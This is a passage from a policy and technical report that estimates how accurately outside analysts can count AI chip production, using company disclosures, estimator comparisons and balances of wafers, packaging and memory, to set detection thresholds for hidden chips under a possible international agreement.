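Nuclear laboratories can estimate some biases by measuring reference materials whose composition they already know. Chip analysts have nothing comparable unless a company publishes a reliable count. They might instead subtract the usual gap between their estimates and past declarations from future gaps. This would work if a state had been honest at first and started cheating later. But if a state had always hidden 100,000 chips a year, the record would look the same as if the analysts had always estimated 100,000 too many, so the correction would also remove the evidence of cheating.

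Many intervals for chip output rest partly on the judgement of an expert, who may be overconfident. Suppose that intervals labelled 90% contain the truth only half the time, with misses equally common on both sides. An analyst who trusts them might calculate a σ of 10% when the real figure is about 24%. A quarter of honest declarations would then set off an alarm meant to go off for only 5% of them. With the alarm level corrected, the detection threshold would be about 800,000 chips by the simple formula, and higher on a logarithmic scale. The best protection is to compare the expert's past intervals with figures that later became known.

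### What an alarm proves

A 5% false alarm rate means that 5% of honest declarations set off the alarm. The chance that a given alarm is false can be higher than 5%, because it also depends on how common cheating is. We can calculate that chance with *Bayes' rule*.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 declarations are false, each hiding 329,000 chips. With a σ of 100,000 chips, the alarm goes off for 19 of the 20 false declarations and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or 28%, are due to cheating. At these error rates, an alarm is more likely to be false than correct whenever fewer than one declaration in 20 is false.

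Lyman misinterprets the 95% detection probability when he explains the Rokkasho figure. He writes that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kilograms before one could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. The 95% is the chance that a diversion of that size would set off the alarm. The chance that a diversion has happened, given an alarm, could be much higher or lower.

A stricter alarm makes a larger share of alarms correct but misses more cheats. With a 1% false alarm rate, the same 1,000 declarations would produce about 10 false alarms and 17 correct ones, so 63% of alarms would be due to cheating, but the analyst would miss three cheats instead of one. For plutonium, Lyman argued for accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer diversions, as people do with airport security. That is easier to accept if an alarm leads only to a polite request for an explanation, but it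 would be reckless if an alarm led straight to sanctions.

An analyst learns more from the size of the gap than from the alarm alone. Suppose again that 2% of declarations are false. The gap of 200,000 in the opening example is most suspicious if every cheat hides exactly 200,000 chips. Even then, a cheat is only about 7.4 times as likely as an honest state to produce that gap, which raises the probability of cheating from 2% to 13%. For a gap of 329,000, the same calculation gives 82%, though both gaps set off the alarm.

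The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but mainly against large violations. If every false declaration hides 329,000 chips, a declaration that does not set off the alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being false, down from 2% before the test. If each hides 100,000, the chance falls only to 1.6%.

The weak point in all these calculations is the starting figure of 2%, because there is no record to base it on. A government that trusts its rival might start at 0.5%, and one that expects cheating might start at 30%. After an ordinary alarm, with the error rates used here, the first government would put the chance of cheating at about 9% and the second at about 89%, so the same public data could leave them as far apart as before.

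A gap can also be real without anyone having cheated. In March 2005, the safeguards department at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant noticed that less material was arriving at a measuring tank than the records implied. The missing material was still inside the plant. Lyman reports that a pipe had been leaking for months and that the spilled liquid held an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium.

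## How far public estimates miss the true output

Setting a detection threshold for AI chips requires a value for σ. The best evidence would be a long record of estimates alongside true counts. Chipmakers seldom publish counts, but Nvidia, Amazon and the Chinese designer Cambricon have each released some. Epoch AI's estimates are the easiest to compare with them, because the group publishes its price assumptions and corrections along with its totals.

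### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI therefore starts its estimate from data centre revenue, which Nvidia splits into computing and networking. Computing revenue was $111.0 billion from February to October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

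Epoch AI then divides the revenue among chip models. Nvidia gives partial figures when it presents its results. For example, it said that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200), brought in nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. Where Nvidia gives no figure, Epoch AI relies on launch dates and the company's comments.

Dividing each model's revenue by its average price then gives the number of chips. Nvidia publishes no price list, so Epoch AI collects prices from press reports and analysts, who can disagree widely. The bank HSBC's figure for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips comes to $36,000 per chip, while figures from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis go as high as $49,000. Some of that money pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia counts separately, and some goes to other companies that supply parts of the rack. Epoch AI settled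 on $33,000–42,000 for the first main version of Blackwell.

Suppose Nvidia earns $35 billion in computing revenue in a quarter, and Blackwell accounts for 70% of it, or $24.5 billion. At $37,000 per chip, that is about 660,000 chips. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's price range give 580,000 and 740,000 chips, respectively.

Estimating output takes more guesswork when a company discloses less. AMD reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors, and Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips brought in between 25% and 40% of the combined revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Google buys its AI chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom, whose accounts do not show what Google paid. Epoch AI infers Google's spending from Broadcom's total AI revenue, and the price of a TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. If a TPU v7 costs $4,800 to make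 and Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google pays $12,000. The price would be $9,600 at a 50% margin and $13,700 at 65%. Other estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

Epoch AI calculates the chip count many times, each time drawing every uncertain number at random from its range. Its 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the results. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of these intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 25% on a logarithmic scale. With an error of that size, a state that declares 1 million chips would have to make 2.25 million to reach the detection threshold.

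The interval reflects only the doubts that the analysts put into the model, so it still needs checking against real counts.

### Three companies that released counts

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The errors nearly cancel in the combined total, 6.84 million against 7 million, which is only 2% too low. This suggests that the model assigns some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The errors cancel less well in computing power, where the total is about 7% too low, because each Blackwell chip counts for 2.3 to 2.5 H100e.

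Huang's figures are round numbers, so the true errors could be larger or smaller. The 6 million on his slide for Blackwell counts dies, and each chip contains two. If he rounded to the nearest million dies, Nvidia had shipped between 2.75 million and 3.25 million chips, and the model was 8–22% too low. For Hopper, the same rounding would put the error between 4% too low and 23% too high. Epoch AI says the head of a listed company would most likely round down. In that case, the Blackwell estimate was at least 15% too low.

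The Hopper result is also less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions after seeing Nvidia's figures. Its January 2026 changelog records a programming error that had made the model use higher 2024 and 2025 prices than intended and therefore underestimate the number of chips. After the correction, the Hopper estimate was apparently above Nvidia's disclosed number. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the Hopper total almost back to its earlier level.

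The Hopper error without this adjustment is hard to estimate because it depends on the average price assumed per chip. Huang also said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, Epoch AI's own figure for Hopper revenue, about $126 billion, would mean 5 million chips, 25% more than Nvidia disclosed. At an average of $30,000, it would mean 4.2 million.

It makes sense for Epoch AI to learn from a disclosure, since it wants the best possible estimate. But an analyst who did the same when checking a declaration could adjust away the evidence of hidden chips. The analyst would need to settle on price assumptions, and preferably publish the code, before the declaration arrived.

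Amazon provided a stricter test, because Epoch AI published its estimate before Amazon disclosed a figure. In early January 2026, Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for its own data centres, at about 2.5 million. On February 5, Amazon said it had "landed" more than 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number. If Amazon had been submitting declarations, an honest declaration would have appeared to leave out about 1.1 million chips.

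Epoch AI had started from two large data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi. It estimated from satellite images and statements by Amazon that they held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips this was. A version of the calculation it published later gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million, so the disclosed number falls inside the interval, near the bottom. A Morgan Stanley forecast from a year earlier, of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025 alone, fits the disclosure better. Epoch AI had said that Amazon was the company whose numbers it trusted least, and it has since adopted Amazon's figure.

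In its annual report for 2025, Cambricon reported producing 127,673 units and selling 117,436. These include some small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates from the small chips' revenue that about 7,200 of them were sold, which leaves about 110,200 sales of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. The average price works out at 58,760 yuan, or about $8,500.

Without the unit counts, an analyst using the revenue method would have had to estimate the average price. Press reports in September 2025 put the Siyuan 590's price at 60,000–80,000 yuan. Dividing Cambricon's data centre revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by the midpoint gives about 92,600 chips, 16% too few. Using the average price for 2024, about 46,560 yuan, gives 139,000, or 26% too many. Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance, which bought most of the 2024 output, had negotiated a discount, and that demand rose in 2025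 when the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China. An analyst might guess that prices were rising for those reasons but would struggle to estimate by how much.

Cambricon also sold 8% fewer chips than it made that year, so even a perfect count of sales would have understated its production.

### When estimators agree

Where no company has released a count, analysts can still compare estimates with one another. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI have both estimated how many 3-nanometre wafers TSMC shipped in each quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's figures are higher by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. If the errors were random, Epoch AI's figure would probably have been lower at least once. Epoch AI suggests the difference arises because it uses the same price per wafer in every quarter, while the real average changes with the mix of customers and process versions. Its range for that price, $17,000–22,000,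 by itself implies a σ of about 8%.

Estimates of packaging vary more. Epoch AI calculates that Google's TPUs used 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and Global Semi Research says about 80,000. JP Morgan's figure is 96,000, or 19% more than Epoch AI's. For 2024, JP Morgan's figure was 37% higher, at 70,000 wafers against 51,000. JP Morgan counts everything that Broadcom ordered, which may include chips for Meta, and does not publish its method, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gap is error. The estimates for AMD in 2025 are much closer, with 55,000 wafers from Epoch AI and 52,000 from JP Morgan.

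Two estimators can agree and both be wrong, especially if they use the same sources. SemiWiki is the main source for Epoch AI's figures on TSMC's packaging capacity. It also estimates Google's and AMD's shares of that capacity, and Epoch AI cites those estimates as support for its own. Comparing the two sets of estimates could reveal a mistake in Epoch AI's chip counts, but if SemiWiki has the total capacity wrong, both may be wrong in the same way. Similarly, SemiAnalysis is a rival estimator but also a source for many of Epoch AI's chip prices.

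An error shared by two estimates cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose two analysts use the same mistaken yield, which typically puts both off by 15%, and each also makes independent errors of typically 8%. Their estimates will typically differ by 11% (8% times the square root of 2), but each will typically miss the true output by 17% (the square root of 15² + 8²). The disagreement between estimators is therefore closer to a minimum for σ than to a measurement of it.

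### Huawei's missing numbers

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, does not publish shipment figures for its Ascend series. The two main models in 2025 were the 910B and the more powerful 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package. Estimates of how many Huawei made that year differ fourfold.

The lowest estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, who told a Congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). A month earlier, the bank Mizuho had forecast 700,000 (TechNode, *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges*, 2025). Bernstein's total was also 700,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000. The market research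 firm IDC later put Huawei's shipments for the year at about 812,000 (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*).

| Estimator | Ascends in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Production capacity |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | Shipments of the whole 910 series |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 of each main model |
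| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, including those with imported dies |
| IDC | 812,000 | Shipments in China |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, based on other analysts' figures |

Much of the fourfold gap may come from people counting different things. Kessler said that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Epoch AI suggests that he may have meant only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. SemiAnalysis counted every finished Ascend, including those with processor dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million such dies and that its output would have been much lower without them. Most of its HBM was also foreign.

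A declaration would have the same ambiguity unless the agreement removed it. If states had to declare only chips made wholly at home, China could truthfully have left out several hundred thousand Huawei chips. If they had to declare every chip assembled on their territory, the declared total would exceed an estimate of domestic die production, and an analyst comparing the two might miss hidden chips.

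But scope is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Patel and colleagues rejected the figure of 200,000. They argued that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's domestic dies, could soon produce over a million of them using a small percentage of its advanced capacity.

Huawei's reported revenue also makes it hard to believe that it sold only 200,000 chips. Its AI chip revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). With 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 each, about the price of a Blackwell, for a product slower than an H100. With 805,000, it would be about $9,300 each, which looks rather low because Cambricon charged only slightly less for a chip with less than half the computing power of the average Ascend. With 500,000, it would be $15,000 each, which is also believable.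 The revenue figure might leave out chips that Huawei kept for itself, and it can't establish the true output without a reliable price.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips is 15% higher than Bernstein's 700,000, but it implies 39% more dies. Each 910C needs two dies, so Bernstein's even split between the two models would require 1.05 million, while SemiAnalysis's mix would require 1.46 million. A Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives up to 1 million dies for 2025, which supports Bernstein's estimate. But that figure came from unnamed people describing Huawei's plans, and IEEE ComSoc, which carried the same report, adds that it included dies already in stock and Huawei's internal estimates of yield.

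Converted to computing power at Epoch AI's rates, Bernstein's chips add up to about 390,000 H100e and SemiAnalysis's to about 550,000. Epoch AI's own estimate is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 450,000–620,000, which excludes Bernstein's figure. The interval implies a σ of about 10%, much smaller than the 25% typical of Epoch AI's estimates, even though Huawei discloses far less than Nvidia. Epoch AI says it trusts SemiAnalysis more because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed. That may be right, but such a narrow interval makes little allowance for error in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

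Specialists disagree even about what the public estimates are. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, "double the highest public estimates", but Mizuho's forecast of 700,000 was already public.

### Forecasts for 2026

The forecasts for this year differ largely because they count different chips. Epoch AI's median for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, equal to 880,000 H100e. Patel and colleagues had forecast 250,000–300,000, but they counted only the 910Cs that could be made with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's total includes 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The other 1.26 million consist of 750,000 with slower, non-HBM memory, 430,000 with stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM.

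The two estimates for Chinese HBM are close partly because they have a common source. Epoch AI's calculation starts from SemiAnalysis's figures for how many wafers CXMT, China's leading memory maker, devotes to HBM. Epoch AI also notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But half of Epoch AI's total comes from another press report, about Huawei's plan to ship 750,000 of one model. If both reports are based on the same plan, the match is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei is making.

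Other figures are harder to reconcile. In April 2026, DIGITIMES forecast that all Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2026, up 136% from 2025, with Huawei accounting for more than half. This implies about 900,000 for 2025, but IDC's total for that year was 1.65 million, as Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* reports. If Huawei alone had shipped 812,000 high-end chips in 2025, the DIGITIMES total would leave only 88,000 for everyone else, fewer than Cambricon sold. DIGITIMES must therefore either exclude some Ascends from its high-end category or have a lower estimate for Huawei.

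In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The top of this range is 2.6 times the bottom. The estimate amounts to 1–2% of the institute's figure for American production, while Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's percentage would be smaller if it were measured against all American production, but probably not by enough to match the institute's.

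### Working error sizes

The two estimates for Nvidia were 15% too low and 8% too high, which gives a typical error of about 13%. Rounding and the price adjustment are reasons to use a slightly larger σ, such as 15%. But two comparisons are very weak evidence. Even if they were independent, they would be compatible with any σ from about 7% to 57% at 90% confidence.

For companies in open economies that do not report AI chip revenue separately, such as Amazon and Google, a σ of 35% seems reasonable. An error as large as the one for Trainium2 would then occur about one time in ten. With a σ of 25%, in line with Epoch AI's usual intervals, it would occur about one time in fifty, which would be unlucky for the only estimate that Epoch AI published before a company disclosed the answer.

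Nobody has been able to check an estimate for Huawei against a true count. The gap between the Bernstein and SemiAnalysis estimates, measured in H100e, would suggest a σ of about 25% if their errors were independent. But they probably share some errors, since everyone works from the same few leaks and supplier reports. A shared error of 30% would raise σ to about 40%. Treating the whole range of estimates, from 200,000 to 812,000 chips, as a 90% interval gives a σ of 43%, although differences in scope account for some of that range.

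The table gives σ on a logarithmic scale. The working values are judgements based on two rounded figures from one company, one disclosure by Amazon, Cambricon's accounts and a few comparisons between estimators. As far as anyone knows, none of these companies was trying to hide chips from analysts.

| Quantity | Optimistic σ | Working σ | Cautious σ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's wafers, by process | 8% | 10% | 15% | Range of wafer prices; four quarterly comparisons with SemiAnalysis |
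| Yearly chips, open producer with detailed accounts (Nvidia) | 10% | 15% | 25% | Two rounded disclosures, one of which influenced the estimate |
| Yearly chips, open producer without separate accounts (Amazon, Google) | 25% | 35% | 60% | One disclosure, by Amazon |
| Yearly output, opaque producer (Huawei) | 25% | 40% | 60% | Disagreement between estimators; no disclosed count |

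## Thresholds for output diverted from known factories

Nvidia discloses more about its AI chips than most designers do, but estimates of its yearly output still have a typical error of about 15%. With that error, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 95% chance of detecting hidden production only if it reaches 640,000 chips for every million declared. For a company that does not report its AI chips separately, such as Amazon, the threshold is 2.2 million hidden chips for every million declared.

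An analyst might do better by counting the parts. Every AI chip needs processor dies, memory and packaging, which only a few companies supply. The analyst estimates how much of each the suppliers produced in a year and subtracts what the known designers used to get a residual. If a factory leaves chips out of its declaration, their parts should show up in that residual.

This works only if suppliers report their figures honestly. If a memory maker recorded a secret sale of HBM as ordinary memory, the estimate of HBM supply would omit it too, and the residual would be the same as if nobody had hidden anything.

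### A balance for 2025

A balance has to compare supply and use at the same point in production. Epoch AI assumes that a factory finishes the logic wafers about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging and memory are used about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore moves part of each quarter's chip sales to the previous quarter. It also adds chips that designers had made but not yet sold. Without these adjustments, parts would seem to go missing whenever the industry was growing.

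**Logic wafers.** TSMC's revenue from 5-nanometre wafers in 2025 was $37.96 billion. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the average price is $16,000 to $19,000 per wafer. TSMC would have shipped 2.37 million wafers at the low price and 2.00 million at the high price, a difference of about 375,000. At 42 working dies per wafer, that difference is enough for more than 15 million H100-size dies. Nvidia's B300, its best-selling AI chip by the end of 2025, uses two dies of about that size, so the same wafers could supply nearly 8 million B300s.

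The detection threshold equals the full width of a 90% interval, so uncertainty about the price of a 5-nanometre wafer would alone prevent reliable detection of any diversion smaller than 375,000 wafers. That is nearly as many as the four big American designers together used in 2025, which was about 380,000, or only about 10% of the world's supply of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers. The 3-nanometre price adds another 340,000 wafers of uncertainty.

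**Packaging.** TSMC could process 35,000–40,000 CoWoS wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily, it averaged 50,000–57,500 wafers per month, or 600,000–690,000 for 2025, with a midpoint of 645,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 of these wafers, Google 81,000 and AMD 55,000. Its total for these three and Amazon is 87% of supply, which leaves about 48,000 for Amazon. The remaining 13%, or 84,000 wafers, is not attributed to any of the four.

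To convert packaging wafers into chips, Epoch AI calculates the area of each package, allowing 11 by 11 millimetres for each HBM stack. An H100 package, with an 814-square-millimetre die and room for six stacks, covers about 1,540 square millimetres. The common version has only five working stacks and a dummy, as SemiAnalysis explains. A B300 package, with two dies and eight stacks, covers about 2,570 square millimetres. With the same wafer-edge correction used for dies, about 27 H100 packages or 14 B300 packages fit on one wafer.

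Costs can be used to estimate chips per wafer for the B300's predecessor, the B200, which has the same layout, and the result is similar. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per chip, or about 15 chips per wafer at $17,000 per packaging wafer. If 3% of H100 packages and 10% of B300 packages fail, the 84,000 unattributed wafers would be enough for 2.2 million H100s or 1.1 million B300s.

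The figure for B300s may be too high. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers for 5.4 million chips in 2026, or only about nine chips per wafer. Those chips include the newer Rubin design, and some of the wafers are for other products. At nine chips per wafer, the residual would be enough for about 760,000 chips.

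**Memory.** Micron put the world HBM market at $35 billion in 2025, and the four designers bought an estimated 90% of it. The remaining $3.5 billion would buy about 233 million gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. A B300 has 288 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so this would be enough for about 0.8 million B300s or 2.9 million H100s. Epoch AI gives a price range of $14–17 per gigabyte for the generation of HBM used in Blackwell chips, which puts the B300 figure between about 710,000 and 870,000.

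| Part | Supply in 2025 | Share used by the four designers | Residual | Chips the residual could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3 and 5 nm) | 3.8 million wafers | 10% | 3.4 million wafers | Tens of millions, but most of these wafers carry phone and computer chips |
| CoWoS packaging | 645,000 wafers | 87% | 84,000 wafers | 1.1 million B300s or 2.2 million H100s |
| HBM | $35 billion | 90% | $3.5 billion | 0.8 million B300s or 2.9 million H100s |

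### Room to hide is not evidence of hiding

Most of the residual probably has an innocent explanation, such as idle capacity, suppliers' stock or purchases by designers that Epoch AI does not track. Meta, for example, said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips. The residual shows only how many chips someone could have made from unaccounted-for parts.

The residual's size and its uncertainty cause separate problems. If an analyst knew that exactly $3.5 billion of HBM had gone to unknown buyers, those buyers could still have used it to make 0.8 million B300s. If every buyer submitted a declaration and the residual fell to zero, give or take $3 billion, several hundred thousand chips could still be hidden within that error. Better declarations from the smaller buyers would solve the problem of the residual's size but not its uncertainty.

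The residual is also very sensitive to small changes in the estimates because it is the difference between two large numbers. The four designers' shares of HBM add up to 95% in TrendForce's figures and 90% in Epoch AI's, so using TrendForce's figures cuts the residual in half. Goldman Sachs put the HBM market at $36 billion instead of $35 billion, and the extra $1 billion would buy memory for more than 800,000 H100s. For packaging, another Epoch AI estimate counted supply over a period eight weeks earlier, which reduced the supply to 580,000–625,000 wafers and the unattributed share to less than 10%.

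One can estimate σ for HBM from Epoch AI's simulations. In about 5% of them, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the suppliers made. If the errors follow a bell curve, the residual of $3.5 billion is 1.645 standard errors above zero, so σ is about $2.1 billion. The detection threshold is 3.29 times that, or $7 billion, which is twice the residual and would buy enough HBM for 1.6 million B300s.

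That σ is probably too small, because Epoch AI's chip counts have differed from disclosed figures by more than the error it assumes. A 15% error in the Nvidia count would shift $3.6 billion of HBM, slightly more than the whole residual. Combining that error with 35% errors for the other three designers gives a σ of about $3.9 billion and a threshold of about 3 million B300s.

If Nvidia declared how many chips of each type it had made, the analyst would no longer need to estimate its sales. The memory in each type is public, so the analyst could multiply it by the declared number of chips and compare the total with the HBM supply. The price per gigabyte would still be uncertain, with a σ of about 6%, as would the size of the market, for which a σ of 5% seems reasonable. Together these give a σ of about $2.7 billion and a threshold of about 2 million B300s, even if every other buyer of HBM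 also submitted an honest declaration.

For packaging, the range of capacity estimates alone gives a threshold of 90,000 wafers, or 1.1 million B300s. A 10% error in the number of good packages per wafer would raise the threshold to about 205,000 wafers, or 2.6 million B300s.

These thresholds are far above the 100,000 H100e that seemed a reasonable target for an agreement signed now. The HBM for 100,000 H100s costs about $120 million, or 0.3% of the 2025 market. To detect its diversion reliably, an analyst would need a σ of about 0.1% of the market, roughly 75 times smaller than the one calculated above.

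A factory could also hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. When packaging fails, the dies and memory in the package are lost, and Epoch AI estimates that 65–95% of Blackwell packages succeed. If Nvidia's 377,000 packaging wafers had all carried B300-size packages, that would have meant about 5.3 million attempts. Declaring a success rate of 89% when the real one was 90% would hide 53,000 chips, equal to more than 100,000 H100e. Even an exact count of parts would not reveal them, because the declaration would account for every wafer and memory stack, listing some as waste. An inspector could ask to see the failed packages, but outsiders cannot count them.

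### The scarcest part sets the limit

Hidden chip production needs every part, so the scarcest one limits output. The packaging residual would allow 1.1 million B300s, but there was unattributed memory for only 0.8 million. H100s use much less memory, so their limit is packaging, which would allow 2.2 million, while there was memory for 2.9 million. A B300 counts for about 2.4 H100e, so either chip gives around 2 million H100e, 20 times the 100,000 target.

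The annual figures average out large changes within the year. In the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, the four designers used 98% and 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity. Their share then fell to 83–86% as TSMC added capacity. Memory became scarcer over the same period, which left much less to divert. The HBM residual fell from 15% in the first quarter of 2025 to 3% in the last, and 3% of that quarter's $11.2 billion market would supply only 78,000 B300s or 280,000 H100s.

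But the 3% is only a rough figure. Nvidia's financial year ended almost four weeks after the calendar year, and Epoch AI assigns all the unfinished chips on Nvidia's balance sheet to the last quarter of 2025, although some of their parts were probably used in January. This makes the quarter look tighter than it was. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) reported that the packaging shortage was easing and that the main shortages were now in memory and TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers. It forecast that AI would take just under 60% of the 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Logic wafers could therefore become a more useful check, because there would be fewer phone chips to hide AI chips among.

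A diverter could still get many AI chips in 2026 from wafers planned for smartphones. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of the 3-nanometre smartphone wafers to AI would produce about 100,000 more Rubin chips, and moving 25% about 700,000. They also expected phone sales to fall because memory had become expensive. A phone maker would normally notice if TSMC failed to deliver its wafers, but a diverter could use wafers that phone makers had cancelled.

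A cheat can also avoid the scarcest input, TSMC's CoWoS packaging, by having another company package the chips. Morgan Stanley expected other companies to process about 85,000 of Nvidia's 595,000 packaging wafers in 2026, slightly more than the entire unattributed supply at TSMC in 2025. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for H200s intended for China, and Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's alternative, EMIB. SemiAnalysis considers the next version of EMIB the most credible rival to CoWoS for large AI chips. As these alternatives grow, a balance that counts only TSMC's packaging will miss more each year.

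Using ordinary memory would loosen the limit even more. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would release 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, about 7% of world demand in 2026. Giving 100,000 chips 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory each would take less than 0.02% of the world's supply, which is too small a share for any public estimate to reveal. The chips would spend more time waiting for data, so the cheat would need more of them to do the same work. Huawei has apparently accepted this drawback for about half of its planned output in 2026.

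Older HBM can distort the estimate because the balance measures memory in dollars. If older stacks cost $12 per gigabyte instead of $15, the same $3.5 billion buys a quarter more memory. An analyst who knew only the value of the missing HBM would underestimate the number of chips it could supply.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the unattributed percentages stayed the same and the supply of parts grew as fast, the output that could be hidden would rise from 2 million H100e in 2025 to 5 million in 2026.

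### Three natural tests

No one has run an experiment in which a company hides chips and analysts try to find them. But three times in 2024 and 2025, large numbers of chips or parts were missing from sales-based counts for other reasons, and outsiders later learned roughly how many.

The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled it before the rules took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December alone. If each stack held 16 gigabytes, the total was 112 million gigabytes, worth $1.3–1.7 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four such stacks, so this was enough for 1.75 million chips.

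Epoch AI's balance seems to show the purchases. Epoch AI could not attribute about $2.65 billion, or 36%, of the HBM supply in that quarter, and the Samsung exports would explain between half and two-thirds of this amount. (Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives the unattributed share as about 38%.) In the next quarter, with the restrictions in force, the unattributed share fell to 15%.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI also says that the four designers used 64–68% of HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was at least 32% in every quarter. Its dollar value jumped mostly because the market grew from $4.9 billion to $7.5 billion. An analyst watching the residual's percentage share would have seen it rise by four points at most, even though enough memory for more than a million chips was leaving for China. The later fall to 15% was a clearer signal, but the memory had already arrived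 by then.

The balance also may not have captured the Samsung exports at all. Epoch AI calculates the size of each quarter's HBM market by dividing one supplier's revenue, usually SK Hynix's or Micron's, by that supplier's estimated market share, so a late surge at Samsung would raise the total only if the market-share estimate reflected it.

Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100, so this stock was equivalent to about 700,000 H100e. It contained about 99 million gigabytes of HBM, worth around $1.5 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or 4% of the 2025 HBM market.

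If Nvidia had left these chips out of a declaration, the parts balance would probably have missed them. The unexplained share of HBM would have risen by four percentage points. With a σ of $2.7 billion, a gap that large would have set off the alarm only about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest declaration.

Companies value unsold goods at what they cost to make, which Epoch AI puts at $3,480 for an H200. The 700,000 H200s reported by Reuters were therefore worth about $2.45 billion, more than a quarter of the $8.8 billion of finished goods on Nvidia's balance sheet in January 2026. But the balance sheet does not break that total down by product. Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of the inventory was AI chips, and the difference between 70% and 80% equals the cost of about 250,000 H200s. Without the Reuters report, an outsider could have seen that Nvidia had a lot of stock but not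 how many H200s it included.

**Written-off H20s.** After the United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down the chips it could no longer sell. Epoch AI attributes $1.9 billion of the loss to inventory. At an estimated production cost of roughly $2,900 per H20, that is 600,000–700,000 chips. Other reports gave the same range.

This is the most encouraging of the three tests. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, so the stock came to about 100,000 H100e, which matches the target. Outsiders could detect the stock from the accounts because the loss involved a single product whose cost they could estimate, and because American law requires listed companies to report such losses. AMD also reported an $800 million loss on its China chip, then reversed $360 million of it after receiving export licences and selling some of the chips.

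A hidden stockpile would be unlikely to produce this kind of evidence. Nvidia recorded a loss because it had lost its customers, but a government secretly collecting chips would want to use them, so the chips would keep their value and nobody would have a reason to write them off.

### Chips traced to their owners

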